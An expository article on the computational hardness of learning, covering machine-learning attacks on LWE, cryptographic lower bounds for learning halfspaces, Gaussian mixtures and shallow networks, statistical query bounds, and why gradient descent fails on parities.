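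*SALSA* handled up to 128 unknowns, but only when the secret had three 1s. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that exhaustive search would also have found all of these secrets. There are only 341,376 such secrets with 128 positions. *SALSA* also needed millions of intercepted examples with the same key.

The main obstacle to learning s is the arithmetic modulo q. If a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ always stayed between 0 and q, the label would be an ordinary linear function and standard regression would find s. Neural networks have trouble when the sum passes q several times. Gradient-based training fails on parities even without noise, because q = 2 and the sum returns to 0 at every second 1.

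PICANTE, a 2023 successor to *SALSA*, therefore preprocesses the data with lattice reduction, a standard tool for finding short vectors. It needs only about 4n intercepted examples, which it combines into millions of new ones. The new examples have many small entries in a, so the sum passes q less often, but their errors are larger. The same group of entries also stays as large as before in every new example. Researchers call the matching entries of the secret "cruel" and the rest "cool". Once an attacker knows the cruel entries, regression can recover the cool ones.

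Until 2026, the networks failed if more than three of the cruel entries were nonzero. Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight by using larger training sets and repeating examples. In tests on a single secret, doubling the amount of training reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 1.6 if every example was new, and by about 3.9 if each appeared fifty times. Larger networks did not help. The preprocessing took about 42 million hours of processor time.

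| Work | Unknowns | Size of q | Secret entries | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SALSA*, 2022 | 128 | 9 bits | 0, 1 | 3 |
| PICANTE, 2023 | 350 | 32 bits | 0, 1 | 60 |
| VERDE, 2023 | 512 | 41 bits | 0, 1 | 63 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 41 bits | −1, 0, 1 | 75 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 28 bits | 0, 1 | 12 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 256 | 12 bits | 0, 1 | 14 |
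| Smallest ML-KEM key | 512 | 12 bits | −3 to 3 | about 350 |

The largest numbers of nonzero entries come from instances with a large modulus, where lattice reduction shrinks most of the entries. FRESCA (2024) reached 1,024 unknowns with a 50-bit modulus. ML-KEM's modulus has 12 bits, so lattice reduction can shrink the entries much less.

The neural network attack and its closest rival, the "Cool and Cruel" attack, both rely heavily on the same lattice reduction preprocessing, but "Cool and Cruel" then finds the cruel entries by trying all combinations. With 512 unknowns and the 41-bit modulus, it recovered secrets with 60 nonzero entries, compared with 75 for the network. With the 28-bit modulus, both reached 12.

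Wenger and colleagues compared the attacks on module-LWE instances that used ML-KEM's modulus and smallest dimension but had artificially sparse secrets. The neural attack and the Cool and Cruel attack recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. A meet-in-the-middle attack distinguished such equations from random ones in less than an hour, but only when the secret had at most 4 nonzero entries. A conventional lattice attack had found no secrets after more than 1,100 hours. In this setting, lattice reduction left 388 of the secret's 512 entries cruel. In a real ML-KEM key, about 267 of those would be nonzero, compared with the eight that the best neural attack has handled on easier instances.

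## Standard learning tasks that inherit cryptographic hardness

Few people outside cryptography need to predict noisy sums modulo q. But learning theorists have shown that an efficient algorithm for any of several familiar learning tasks could be used to solve LWE, so those tasks are hard if LWE is.

### Intersections of halfspaces

A halfspace, or linear threshold function, accepts the points on one side of a flat boundary and is easy to learn from noiseless examples. An intersection of several halfspaces accepts only the points that all of them accept, which makes it a small neural network with one hidden layer of threshold gates.

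Klivans and Sherstov proved that for every constant ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions if approximating short lattice vectors is hard. For n = 10,000 and ε = ¼, that is an intersection of 10 halfspaces. Like Kearns and Valiant, they used a decryption rule as the target, but they took it from lattice-based encryption instead of RSA. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the result applies even to learners whose hypothesis is not a neural network.

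The theorem doesn't cover a fixed number of halfspaces, and its inputs are ciphertexts, which are far from uniform. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, notes that the method also requires a cipher whose decryption rule belongs to the class in question, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to agnostic learning. Many later results instead start from a version of LWE with real numbers.

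### Gaussian points with a hidden direction

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, defined a problem in which each example consists of a vector y of n independent Gaussian numbers and a label

z = γ(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) + e (mod 1).

Here w is a secret direction, e is a small Gaussian error, and γ determines how quickly the label cycles from 0 to 1 as y moves along w. They proved that if γ is at least 2√n and γ divided by the size of the error is at most polynomial, an efficient way to tell these labels from random ones would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a more direct proof by converting ordinary LWE examples into continuous ones.

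In a toy LWE problem with q = 100 and the secret (1, −1, 1, 1), the input (37, 82, 5, 61) has the exact value 21, and an error of 1 makes the label 22.

1. Divide everything by 100, which gives the input (0.37, 0.82, 0.05, 0.61) and the label 0.22. Add a little Gaussian noise so that the numbers are no longer all multiples of 0.01. (The figures below leave this noise out.)
2. Add a random whole number to each coordinate, chosen so that the result follows a Gaussian distribution. This might give (0.37, −1.18, 1.05, −0.39). The secret's entries are whole numbers, so the exact value also changes by a whole number, from 0.21 to 2.21, and the label is still right modulo 1.
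3. Rescale all the points and apply the same random rotation to each, so that the secret direction is equally likely to point anywhere.

We can get unlabeled points by keeping only the examples whose labels are close to 0 and then deleting the labels. For each remaining point, the secret sum is close to a whole number, so the points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the secret direction. Bruna and colleagues call these layers "Gaussian pancakes". If the original labels were random, the same steps produce an ordinary Gaussian cloud. An algorithm that tells these layers apart from the ordinary cloud therefore solves LWE.

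The layered cloud is exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to the secret one. In 400 dimensions, Bruna and colleagues' theorem applies if the layers are at most about 0.06 standard deviations apart. The layers are separate when the points are projected exactly onto the secret direction. If the projection is off by two degrees, the layers blur together until the density varies by less than 1%, and fewer than one direction in 10^500 is within two degrees of the secret one.

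Layers that are farther apart are easier to detect. At a spacing of 2.5 standard deviations, the variance in the secret direction is about half the variance in other directions, so an attacker can find the secret direction by measuring variances. At a spacing of 0.06 standard deviations, the relative difference between the variances is below 10^−2000. In general, this attack takes about exp(γ²) steps, which is less than exponential in n only if γ grows more slowly than √n.

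### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture of Gaussians generates each point by picking one of several Gaussian distributions at random and sampling from it. Statisticians use mixtures to model populations made up of distinct groups. In density estimation, the learner receives points from an unknown mixture and must output a program that approximates its density at any location.

Each layer in the hidden-direction problem is a flattened Gaussian, so the layered cloud is very nearly a mixture of slightly more than √n Gaussians. To detect the layers, Bruna and colleagues run a density estimator on the unknown cloud, pick about five random Gaussian points, and check whether the estimated density at each is within 3% of the ordinary Gaussian density. An accurate estimate for a layered cloud must be close to zero in the gaps between layers, so it in effect locates the hidden direction.

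Gupte and colleagues reduced the number of components needed for hardness by using LWE secrets that are mostly zeros, since the number grows with the secret's Euclidean norm. If LWE takes more than polynomial time, mixtures of n^ε Gaussians are hard to learn for every constant ε > 0. If it takes nearly exponential time, slightly more than log n components are enough.

Polynomially many points contain enough information to estimate the density, so the obstacle is again computation time. Efficient algorithms exist if the number of components is constant or if the components are far enough apart. Nobody knows where between a constant and roughly log n components the general problem becomes hard. The layered clouds can't be used to find this threshold, because an algorithm already handles g layers in about 2^O(g²) steps, which is almost polynomial when g is near √log n.

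### Halfspaces with noisy labels

Tiegel used the layers to show that noise can make even a single halfspace hard to learn. He kept the examples whose continuous LWE labels were near 0 or ½, and relabelled the first group +1 and the second −1. This produces a stack of layers with alternating labels. If the original labels were random, the new ones are coin flips, so a learner that does noticeably better than chance on the layers solves continuous LWE.

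A polynomial can separate alternating layers by changing sign in each gap, which a single flat boundary cannot do. Tiegel turns the polynomial into a halfspace by adding products of the coordinates to the input. For example, x² > 1, which is not a threshold on x, is a threshold on the second entry of the pair (x, x²). In the enlarged space, some halfspace correctly classifies all but the outermost layers. Yet no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, even if it can output any kind of hypothesis.

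Massart noise, a milder kind of noise, flips each label with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds η. Efficient algorithms guarantee an error only slightly above η, but if η is 10% and only one label in a thousand is wrong, the guarantee is still about 10%. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient learner can reduce the error below a constant fraction of η. The LWE errors blur the layers, and where layers of opposite labels overlap, a label could be equally likely to be right or wrong. Massart noise does not allow this, so they had to remove some of the negative points.

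Tiegel also considered Gaussian inputs. He kept every example and labelled it +1 if z is below ½ and −1 otherwise, which divides space into alternating stripes. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so each stripe contains slightly more points than the next one out. A halfspace whose boundary passes through the centre, perpendicular to the secret direction, therefore beats chance by on the order of 1/√d in d dimensions, or roughly 1% for d = 10,000. A learner needs nearly exponential time to find such a small advantage.

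*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves hardness for larger edges, even if the boundary must pass through the origin. The table shows what is possible and what is hard for each kind of noise. "Best error" means the error of the best halfspace.

| Inputs | Noise | Efficient learners achieve | Hard to achieve |
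|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Any accuracy | |
| Any | Same flip probability for every label | Best error + any fixed ε | |
| Any | Flip probability varies up to η | η + any fixed ε | A small enough fraction of η |
| Any | Arbitrary | No general guarantee | Noticeably below 50% |
| Gaussian | Arbitrary | Best error + any fixed ε | Best error + 1/(log d)^0.51 |

These hardness results assume that LWE takes nearly exponential time. The assumption must be this strong because adding products makes the input far longer than the original vector, so a task that takes slightly more than polynomial time in the original length could take only polynomial time in the new length. The proofs use plain LWE, so the quantum attack on structured lattices that Anthropic announced does not affect them.

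Huang and Juba also applied their method to fairness auditing, in which an auditor looks for the subgroup that a decision rule treats most unequally. They measure unfairness as a subgroup's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If half the population has a 40% acceptance rate and the overall rate is 50%, that half's unfairness is 0.05. For subgroups defined by halfspaces, no efficient auditor can always find one with at least a 1/polynomial(d) fraction of the maximum unfairness, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

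### Periodic neurons and shallow networks

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a single artificial neuron that takes a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs and outputs its cosine:

f(x) = cos(2πγ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)).

Taking the cosine of 2πz turns a continuous LWE label z into a slightly noisy output of this neuron. If worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can learn the neuron even weakly when γ is at least 2√d and the noise is at least 1/polynomial(d). An algorithm with unlimited time could learn it from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than linearly in d.

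If the noise is below roughly exp(−d³), an efficient algorithm can learn the neuron from d + 1 examples. It uses lattice reduction, and a one-dimensional version of continuous LWE shows how this works. Suppose the secret is 7, and the inputs are 1.414 and 1.732. The labels are the fractional parts of 7 times each input, 0.898 and 0.124. Lattice reduction looks for a whole-number combination of the inputs that is almost zero, such as

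11 · 1.414 − 9 · 1.732 = −0.034.

The same combination of the labels is 8.762, and subtracting the nearest whole number, 9, leaves −0.238. Because −0.034 is small, its product with the secret lies between −½ and ½, so that product is exactly −0.238. Dividing −0.238 by −0.034 gives the secret, 7.

An error of 0.01 in the first label would change the answer to about 3.8, because the calculation multiplies that error by 11. In d dimensions the multipliers are exponentially large, so the method works only if the errors are exponentially small. The cosine is also the same for z and −z, so Song and colleagues recover the sign with the same kind of search.

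A network with one hidden layer of polynomially many ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, can closely approximate the cosine neuron, so such networks are also hard to learn on Gaussian inputs if the labels contain a little noise.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves, under a different assumption, that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn. A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from a constant number of seed bits. Daniely and Vardi assume that some local generators produce outputs polynomially longer than the seed, such as n² bits from n. *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson, 2010) explains how to view such a generator as a learning problem. The seed is the unknown rule, each input is a list of seed positions, and the label is the output bit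 computed from those positions, so a learner that predicts new labels breaks the generator.

Song and colleagues point out that this assumption concerns typical seeds, whereas their own result needs only some lattices to be hard. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka later proved that two-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even without noise. They relied on a variant of LWE in which rounding replaces the random errors.

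### Juntas, DNF formulas and noisy parities

Other results use LPN and concern uniformly random input bits. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved in 2006 that an efficient algorithm for learning noisy parities of few variables would also learn juntas and DNF formulas. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits, such as Blum and colleagues' parity-and-majority rule, which depends on 2 log n bits.

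The majority of three bits agrees with the first bit on six of the eight possible inputs, so it looks like a one-bit parity with a quarter of its labels wrong. In general, any non-constant function of k bits, or its negation, agrees with some parity of those bits with probability at least ½ + 2^(−k).

An LPN algorithm can't find this parity directly, because it requires random errors and these depend on the input. The majority differs from the first bit exactly when both other bits differ from it. Feldman and colleagues solve this by fixing a few random strings. They add a random selection of these strings to each input, bit by bit modulo 2, and flip the label if the number of selected strings is odd. On average, every parity cancels out unless it equals 1 on all the fixed strings. Sometimes only one of the relevant parities remains, and its errors are then random. The learner repeats this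 with new strings until the LPN algorithm finds a parity, which reveals some of the relevant bits.

Similarly, every DNF formula with s terms is noticeably correlated with some parity of about log s bits, and boosting turns this small advantage into high accuracy. So if juntas of log n bits or polynomial-size DNF formulas are hard to learn on uniform inputs, noisy parities of about log n bits are hard too.

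A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. Trying every set of k bits takes about n^k steps, and Applebaum and colleagues showed that juntas cannot be learned much faster if one of their public-key schemes is secure. That scheme uses a local generator and relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a small, unusually dense part of a random network.

Learning noisy parities in turn reduces to agnostic learning of halfspaces. Tiegel cites a result of Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio for inputs of n uniformly random bits. A learner that gets within ε of the best halfspace's error in time n^O(1/ε^(2−β)), for some β > 0, could be used to solve LPN in roughly 2^O(n^(1−β/2)) steps, much faster than the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm.

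### How artificial the hard cases are

Real data don't look like the inputs in these constructions. Klivans and Sherstov's inputs are ciphertexts, and Tiegel's first construction pads its inputs with products of their own coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly says that the theorem about intersections of halfspaces means that some distributions can hide a cryptographic problem in the data, not that practical neural networks are unlearnable.

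The results for Gaussian inputs partly address this objection. The Gaussian is one of the best-behaved input distributions. The secret direction is random, so the hardness is not confined to a few contrived targets.

The rules themselves are still unusual. In 400 dimensions, moving a point by about 0.03 standard deviations in the secret direction of Tiegel's stripes is enough to flip its label. Tiegel also observes that in every known hardness result for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, the best halfspace predicts labels barely better than chance.

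Much more is possible if some halfspace through the origin fits well. Huang and Juba cite an efficient algorithm whose error is at most a constant times that of the best such halfspace when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. This result and the algorithms for mixtures of a few Gaussians suggest that typical statistical problems can be much easier than the hard cases. But the cosine neuron shows that well-behaved inputs do not guarantee that a shallow network is learnable. Any such guarantee must also restrict the rule that produces the labels, for example by limiting how rapidly it oscillates.

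## Statistical queries and why they cannot find a parity

The hardness results so far for learning depend on unproved assumptions, such as the hardness of LWE. If a learner can use its data only through averages, we can prove without such assumptions that some simple rules are hard for it to learn. Most known learning methods work this way, or nearly so.

### Learning from averages

Kearns introduced this restriction in 1993, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, because he wanted a general way to learn from data with wrong labels. A rule such as "x₁ and x₄ and x₇" outputs 1 when all the listed bits are 1. The classic learner for such rules starts with every bit on the list and crosses off any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1, so a single wrong label can make it cross off bits that belong there. A more robust learner crosses off a bit only if it estimates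 that the bit is 0 noticeably often when the label is 1, because one wrong label barely changes that estimate.

In the statistical query model, the learner submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query consists of a function q that maps a labelled example to +1 or −1 and a tolerance τ, and the learner receives some number within τ of q's average over random examples. An efficient learner makes polynomially many queries, each with a function that is quick to evaluate and a tolerance of at least 1/polynomial(n). Anyone with random examples can answer such a query by averaging q over about 1/τ² of them, which gives a typical error of τ.

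Kearns proved that any class with an efficient statistical query learner is also efficiently learnable when each label is flipped at random with probability η, for any η below ½. To see why, write the labels as +1 and −1. Every query splits into a part that ignores the label b and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, b) = A(x) + B(x) · b,

where A(x) is half the sum of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and B(x) is half their difference. Flipped labels do not affect the average of A, and they shrink the average of B(x) · b by a factor of 1 − 2η. The learner can estimate the two averages separately and divide the second by 1 − 2η. At η = ¼ this doubles the estimate. It also doubles the error, so the learner needs about four times as many examples. If the learner doesn't know η, it can try many values and keep the hypothesis that agrees best with the noisy data.

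Kearns found that nearly every class then known to be efficiently PAC learnable has a statistical query learner. Linial, Mansour and Nisan's algorithm for shallow circuits already works in this model, because it only averages products of labels and parities. Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin can also be learned with statistical queries if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. A trial halfspace then mislabels a share of the inputs equal to the angle between its boundary and the target's, divided by 180°. If the trial is wrong on 25% of inputs, the target is 45° away, and n such measurements in independent directions determine the target.

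*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) adds k-means clustering, principal component analysis and a noisy form of gradient descent to the list. The few exceptions it lists include Gaussian elimination and bucketing, which groups examples that match exactly on some of their bits.

### How many parities a query can rule out

Suppose the target is a parity of some unknown subset of n uniformly random bits. With ±1 labels, the product of two different parities is the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets. That parity is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, meaning they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

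Now take any query and split it into A and B. Only the part with B depends on the target. If the target is the parity χ_S of the subset S, that part's average is the correlation

c_S = E[B(x) · χ_S(x)].

In the space of functions, uncorrelated parities are like perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the numbers c_S are the coordinates of B along them. By Pythagoras's theorem,

Σ c_S² = E[B(x)²] ≤ 1,

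because B(x) is always −1, 0 or 1. If more than 1/τ² parities had a correlation above τ in size, their squares alone would add up to more than 1. So for all but 1/τ² of the parities, the average of A is a valid answer to the query, and that answer reveals nothing about which of them is the target.

A query can test many parities at once, but only weakly. For example, the majority of the first 99 bits agrees with each of those bits about 54% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. The squares of these 99 correlations add up to about 0.64.

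For n = 100, there are 2^100 parities, or about 10^30. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, so ruling out half takes at least 6 × 10^23 queries. At a billion queries per second, that would take about 20 million years.

This count assumes the learner always gets the least helpful valid answer, but fairer answers would not change much. Kearns showed that if the target is a random parity, the uninformative answers are almost certainly valid for every query an efficient learner makes. Reyzin also cites Yang's theorem that if the answers are true averages over random samples, learning parities requires on the order of 2^n examples in total across those samples.

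### The statistical query dimension

In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), Blum, Furst and colleagues extended the argument to every class of rules. For a given input distribution, they defined the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest d for which the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. Reyzin's survey uses the looser limit 1/d, which allows a short proof by Szörényi.

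Suppose r of these d rules each have a correlation of at least τ with B. The sum of the r rules then has a correlation of at least rτ with B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this number is at most the average square of the sum. That average is at most r + r²/d, since each rule contributes 1 and each pair of different rules at most 1/d. Therefore

(rτ)² ≤ r + r²/d, which gives r ≤ 1/(τ² − 1/d).

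If d is much larger than 1/τ², this limit is close to 1/τ², as it was for parities. The same limit applies to the number of rules with a correlation of −τ or below, so the learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

A small dimension also makes weak learning possible. The learner takes a largest set of nearly uncorrelated rules and queries the target's correlation with each of them. At least one correlation is not tiny, because otherwise the target could be added to the set to make a larger one. The rule with that correlation, or its negation, predicts the target slightly better than chance. A class is thus weakly learnable with polynomially many queries exactly when its dimension is polynomial, provided the learner has a suitable list of rules for each input length.

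For parities of exactly k of the n bits, the dimension is at least the number of ways to choose k bits, n!/(k!(n − k)!). The table shows the minimum number of queries needed to rule out all but one parity when n = 100 and τ = 0.001.

| k | Parities | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 1 |
| 5 | 75 million | 76 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 17 million |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^14 |
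| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 10^23 |

If k is constant, the number of parities is polynomial in n, and the learner can query each one. If k grows like log n, the number of parities grows faster than any polynomial. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10^23 of them. But the truth table of a parity on ten bits has only 1,024 rows, so each of these parities has a DNF formula with 512 terms and a decision tree with 1,024 leaves.

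Blum and colleagues concluded that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn polynomial-size DNF formulas or decision trees, even weakly on uniform inputs. This result applies to ID3, a well-known practical method for building decision trees, and its variants. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that does learn DNF formulas weakly on uniform inputs, but it uses membership queries.

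### Unconditional and cryptographic hardness

The bound for parities needs no unproved assumption because it depends only on how much information the answers contain, so it holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time between queries. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even though the examples contain enough information, because no efficient algorithm can use it.

In the statistical query model, if a learner with unlimited time can weakly learn a class from polynomially many queries, then the class has polynomial dimension, and an efficient learner given the right list of rules can weakly learn it too. Blum and colleagues contrast this with PAC learning, where cryptographic assumptions imply that some classes can be learned from polynomially many examples but not in polynomial time.

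The statistical query bound applies only to algorithms that work with averages, whereas cryptographic hardness applies to every efficient algorithm, but only if the assumption behind it is true. A cipher needs the broader protection because an attacker can look at individual examples. If the secret were a parity and the labels had no noise, no efficient attack based on averages could find it, but Gaussian elimination would.

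### Algorithms that escape the bound

Gaussian elimination typically recovers a parity of 100 bits from little more than 100 noiseless examples. Each example that is not a sum of earlier ones rules out half of the remaining parities, whereas the first query with tolerance 0.001 rules out at most one in 10^24. The tolerance hides the information in individual examples. As Blum and colleagues note, a learner that got exact answers could find the label of any input by asking for the probability of that input with a particular label, which is 2^(−100) if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

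Elimination fails when labels are noisy, but statistical query learners tolerate noise. This raised the question of whether every class learnable with noise has a statistical query learner. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found the first counterexample, parities of the first O(log n · log log n) bits. There are n^O(log log n) of these parities, too many for an efficient statistical query learner, but the block method learns them in polynomial time at any constant noise rate.

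The block method adds up small groups of examples, and statistical queries can't imitate it even when each query covers several examples at once, such as a query for how often two random examples have the same label. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman proved that queries about groups of O(log n) examples do not make any new class weakly learnable. If the parity depends on the first k bits, a random group has the sum that the method needs with probability only about 2^(−k). The method has to search its stored examples for the right groups, which a query can't do because it returns only an average over random groups.

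The running time of the block method grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η), while noise-tolerant learners derived from statistical queries need only polynomial time. Jackson (2001), in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, called it an open question whether every noise-tolerant learner with running time polynomial in this quantity has a statistical query version.

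### When the bound is a good guide

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) observe in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that the best known efficient algorithms for a surprisingly wide range of statistical problems belong to a few restricted families. These include statistical query algorithms and algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. Lower bounds for these families have often correctly predicted where researchers would find no efficient algorithm.

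In the planted clique problem, someone hides a group of k mutually connected points in a random network of n points. With a million points and unlimited time, we could find a hidden group of slightly more than 40 points. The known efficient algorithms need the group to have roughly √n points, or about 1,000. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) extended statistical queries to problems without labels. It showed that, for a closely related version of planted clique, statistical query algorithms fail once k is below n^(½−ε) for any constant ε > 0.

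These predictions can be wrong when the data satisfy exact algebraic relations. Zadik and colleagues considered points in d dimensions whose component along a hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, with ordinary Gaussian noise in all other directions. A two-dimensional example has the points (0.2, 1.1), (−1.8, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.2). Three points in a plane always satisfy a linear relation, and here it is

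1 · (0.2, 1.1) − 3 · (−1.8, 0.1) − 4 · (1.4, 0.2) = (0, 0).

The same relation must hold for the hidden components, so x₁ − 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 0, where each x is +1 or −1. The only solution, apart from reversing all the signs, is x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1. Solving two linear equations then gives the hidden direction, (0.6, 0.8).

In d dimensions there are 2^(d+1) possible combinations of signs, but lattice reduction finds the right one in polynomial time from only d + 1 points. Earlier efficient methods needed on the order of d² points, and lower bounds for low-degree polynomials had suggested that no efficient method could use fewer. In 400 dimensions, this is the difference between 401 points and roughly 160,000.

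This result doesn't contradict a statistical query bound. Diakonikolas and Kane, who independently found a similar algorithm, explain in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) that the general statistical query bound for hidden directions is vacuous when the hidden components take exact values. But they regard lattice reduction as a new example, besides Gaussian elimination, of an efficient method that the restricted families do not capture.

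Both methods tolerate little noise. Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm tolerates only errors in the hidden components that are exponentially small in d. With errors of 1/polynomial(d), lattice reduction fails. For evenly spaced layers, the problem then becomes the Gaussian pancakes of Bruna and colleagues, which are hard to detect if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. The evidence from restricted families and from cryptography therefore agrees in the noisy case.

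The noise has to affect the hidden structure. Zadik and colleagues' data points contain plenty of Gaussian noise, but none in the hidden direction. Planted clique is also noiseless by this standard, since randomly changing a small share of the connections would destroy the clique. They therefore consider the lower bounds better evidence that it is hard to find a group that is merely denser than the rest of the network.

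The bound is not fully reliable even when the noise is in the right place, because the block method succeeds on short noisy parities. On parities of all n bits, though, the method improves little on brute force.

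## Gradient-based training on parities

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error with a loss function, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. These rates of change form the gradient. Each one is an average over training examples, so gradient descent usually fails on parities for the same reason that statistical query algorithms do.

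### What a gradient reveals about the target

Let p(x) be the network's output for the input x, h(x) the correct label (+1 or −1), and g_j(x) the rate at which the output changes with the jth weight. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the jth entry of the gradient, averaged over all inputs, is

E[p(x) · g_j(x)] − E[h(x) · g_j(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target. It is the correlation between h and a function the learner can compute, and statistical queries estimate correlations of this kind. In practice, the training program averages over a batch of b examples, which gives an error of about 1/√b, and then rounds the result. Together, the sampling and rounding errors act like the tolerance of a query.

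Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this to calculate how much the gradient depends on the target. Suppose the target is a random one of the 2^n parities of n bits. As with a statistical query, the squares of g_j's correlations with all these parities add up to at most E[g_j(x)²], so the average square is at most E[g_j(x)²]/2^n. Adding this up over all the weights gives

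Var ≤ G²/2^n, where G² = Σⱼ E[g_j(x)²].

Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets.

For n = 100 and a weight with g_j(x) of typical size 1, changing the target typically changes that weight's gradient by at most about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15). The training program would need about 2^100 examples per batch to measure such a small difference. A larger network hardly helps, because a million such weights make G² only about 2^20 times larger, which reduces the factor of 2^100 to about 2^80. The bound holds for every architecture and also covers common classification losses.

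Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on random parities of n bits. These networks are more than large enough to represent any such parity. As n increased, accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Shamir had proved a similar bound in 2016 for targets that apply a periodic function to a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs, such as the cosine neuron. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies the hardness of parities to whole classes of models. ReLU networks with width proportional to n can represent every parity, so gradient descent cannot learn all such networks in polynomially many steps. This result is worst-case, so most targets in the class could still be easy to learn. Its definition of gradient descent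 also excludes stochastic methods, which use a new random batch at each step.

### Why a fixed parity is also hard

The variance bound is an average over all parities, so some network might still learn a particular one, such as the parity of all n bits. Any single function can be learned trivially by an algorithm that always outputs it. A hardness proof for a fixed parity must therefore specify the network and the training method.

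In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. They proved that for any fixed parity of k bits, the correlation between the trained network's output and the parity almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18), unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in k.

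A ReLU unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and its gradient depends on how strongly this rule correlates with the parity. For random Gaussian weights and a threshold of zero, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), which is about 8 × 10^(−11) for k = 100. The added noise is much larger than this signal, so training becomes little more than a random walk.

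The theorem's constants are too large for it to explain failures at n = 30. With 3,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden units, noise of variance 1 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of about 2,200 bits or more.

The starting weights also matter. If every weight is +1 or −1, the threshold rule is a majority vote in which some bits are flipped. Its correlation with the parity of all n bits shrinks only like 1/√n and is much larger than with typical Gaussian weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that gradient descent starting from ±1 weights can weakly learn parities of almost all the bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) builds on this result but argues that this initialisation is a special case.

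### When small batches make gradient descent universal

A gradient computed from a single example can reveal that example exactly, so the limits on statistical queries no longer apply. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved that gradient descent with one example per step can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to larger batches and showed that the result depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient.

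The construction uses some of the network's weights as memory. Suppose the network outputs 1 − w · Φ(x), where the weight w starts at 0 and Φ takes values between −1 and 1. The output is initially 1 for every input, so only examples labelled 0 contribute to the squared loss. With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with Φ(x) replaced by 0 for examples labelled 1. A second such step can handle the examples labelled 1. Other parts of the network use the stored numbers to determine the next Φ.

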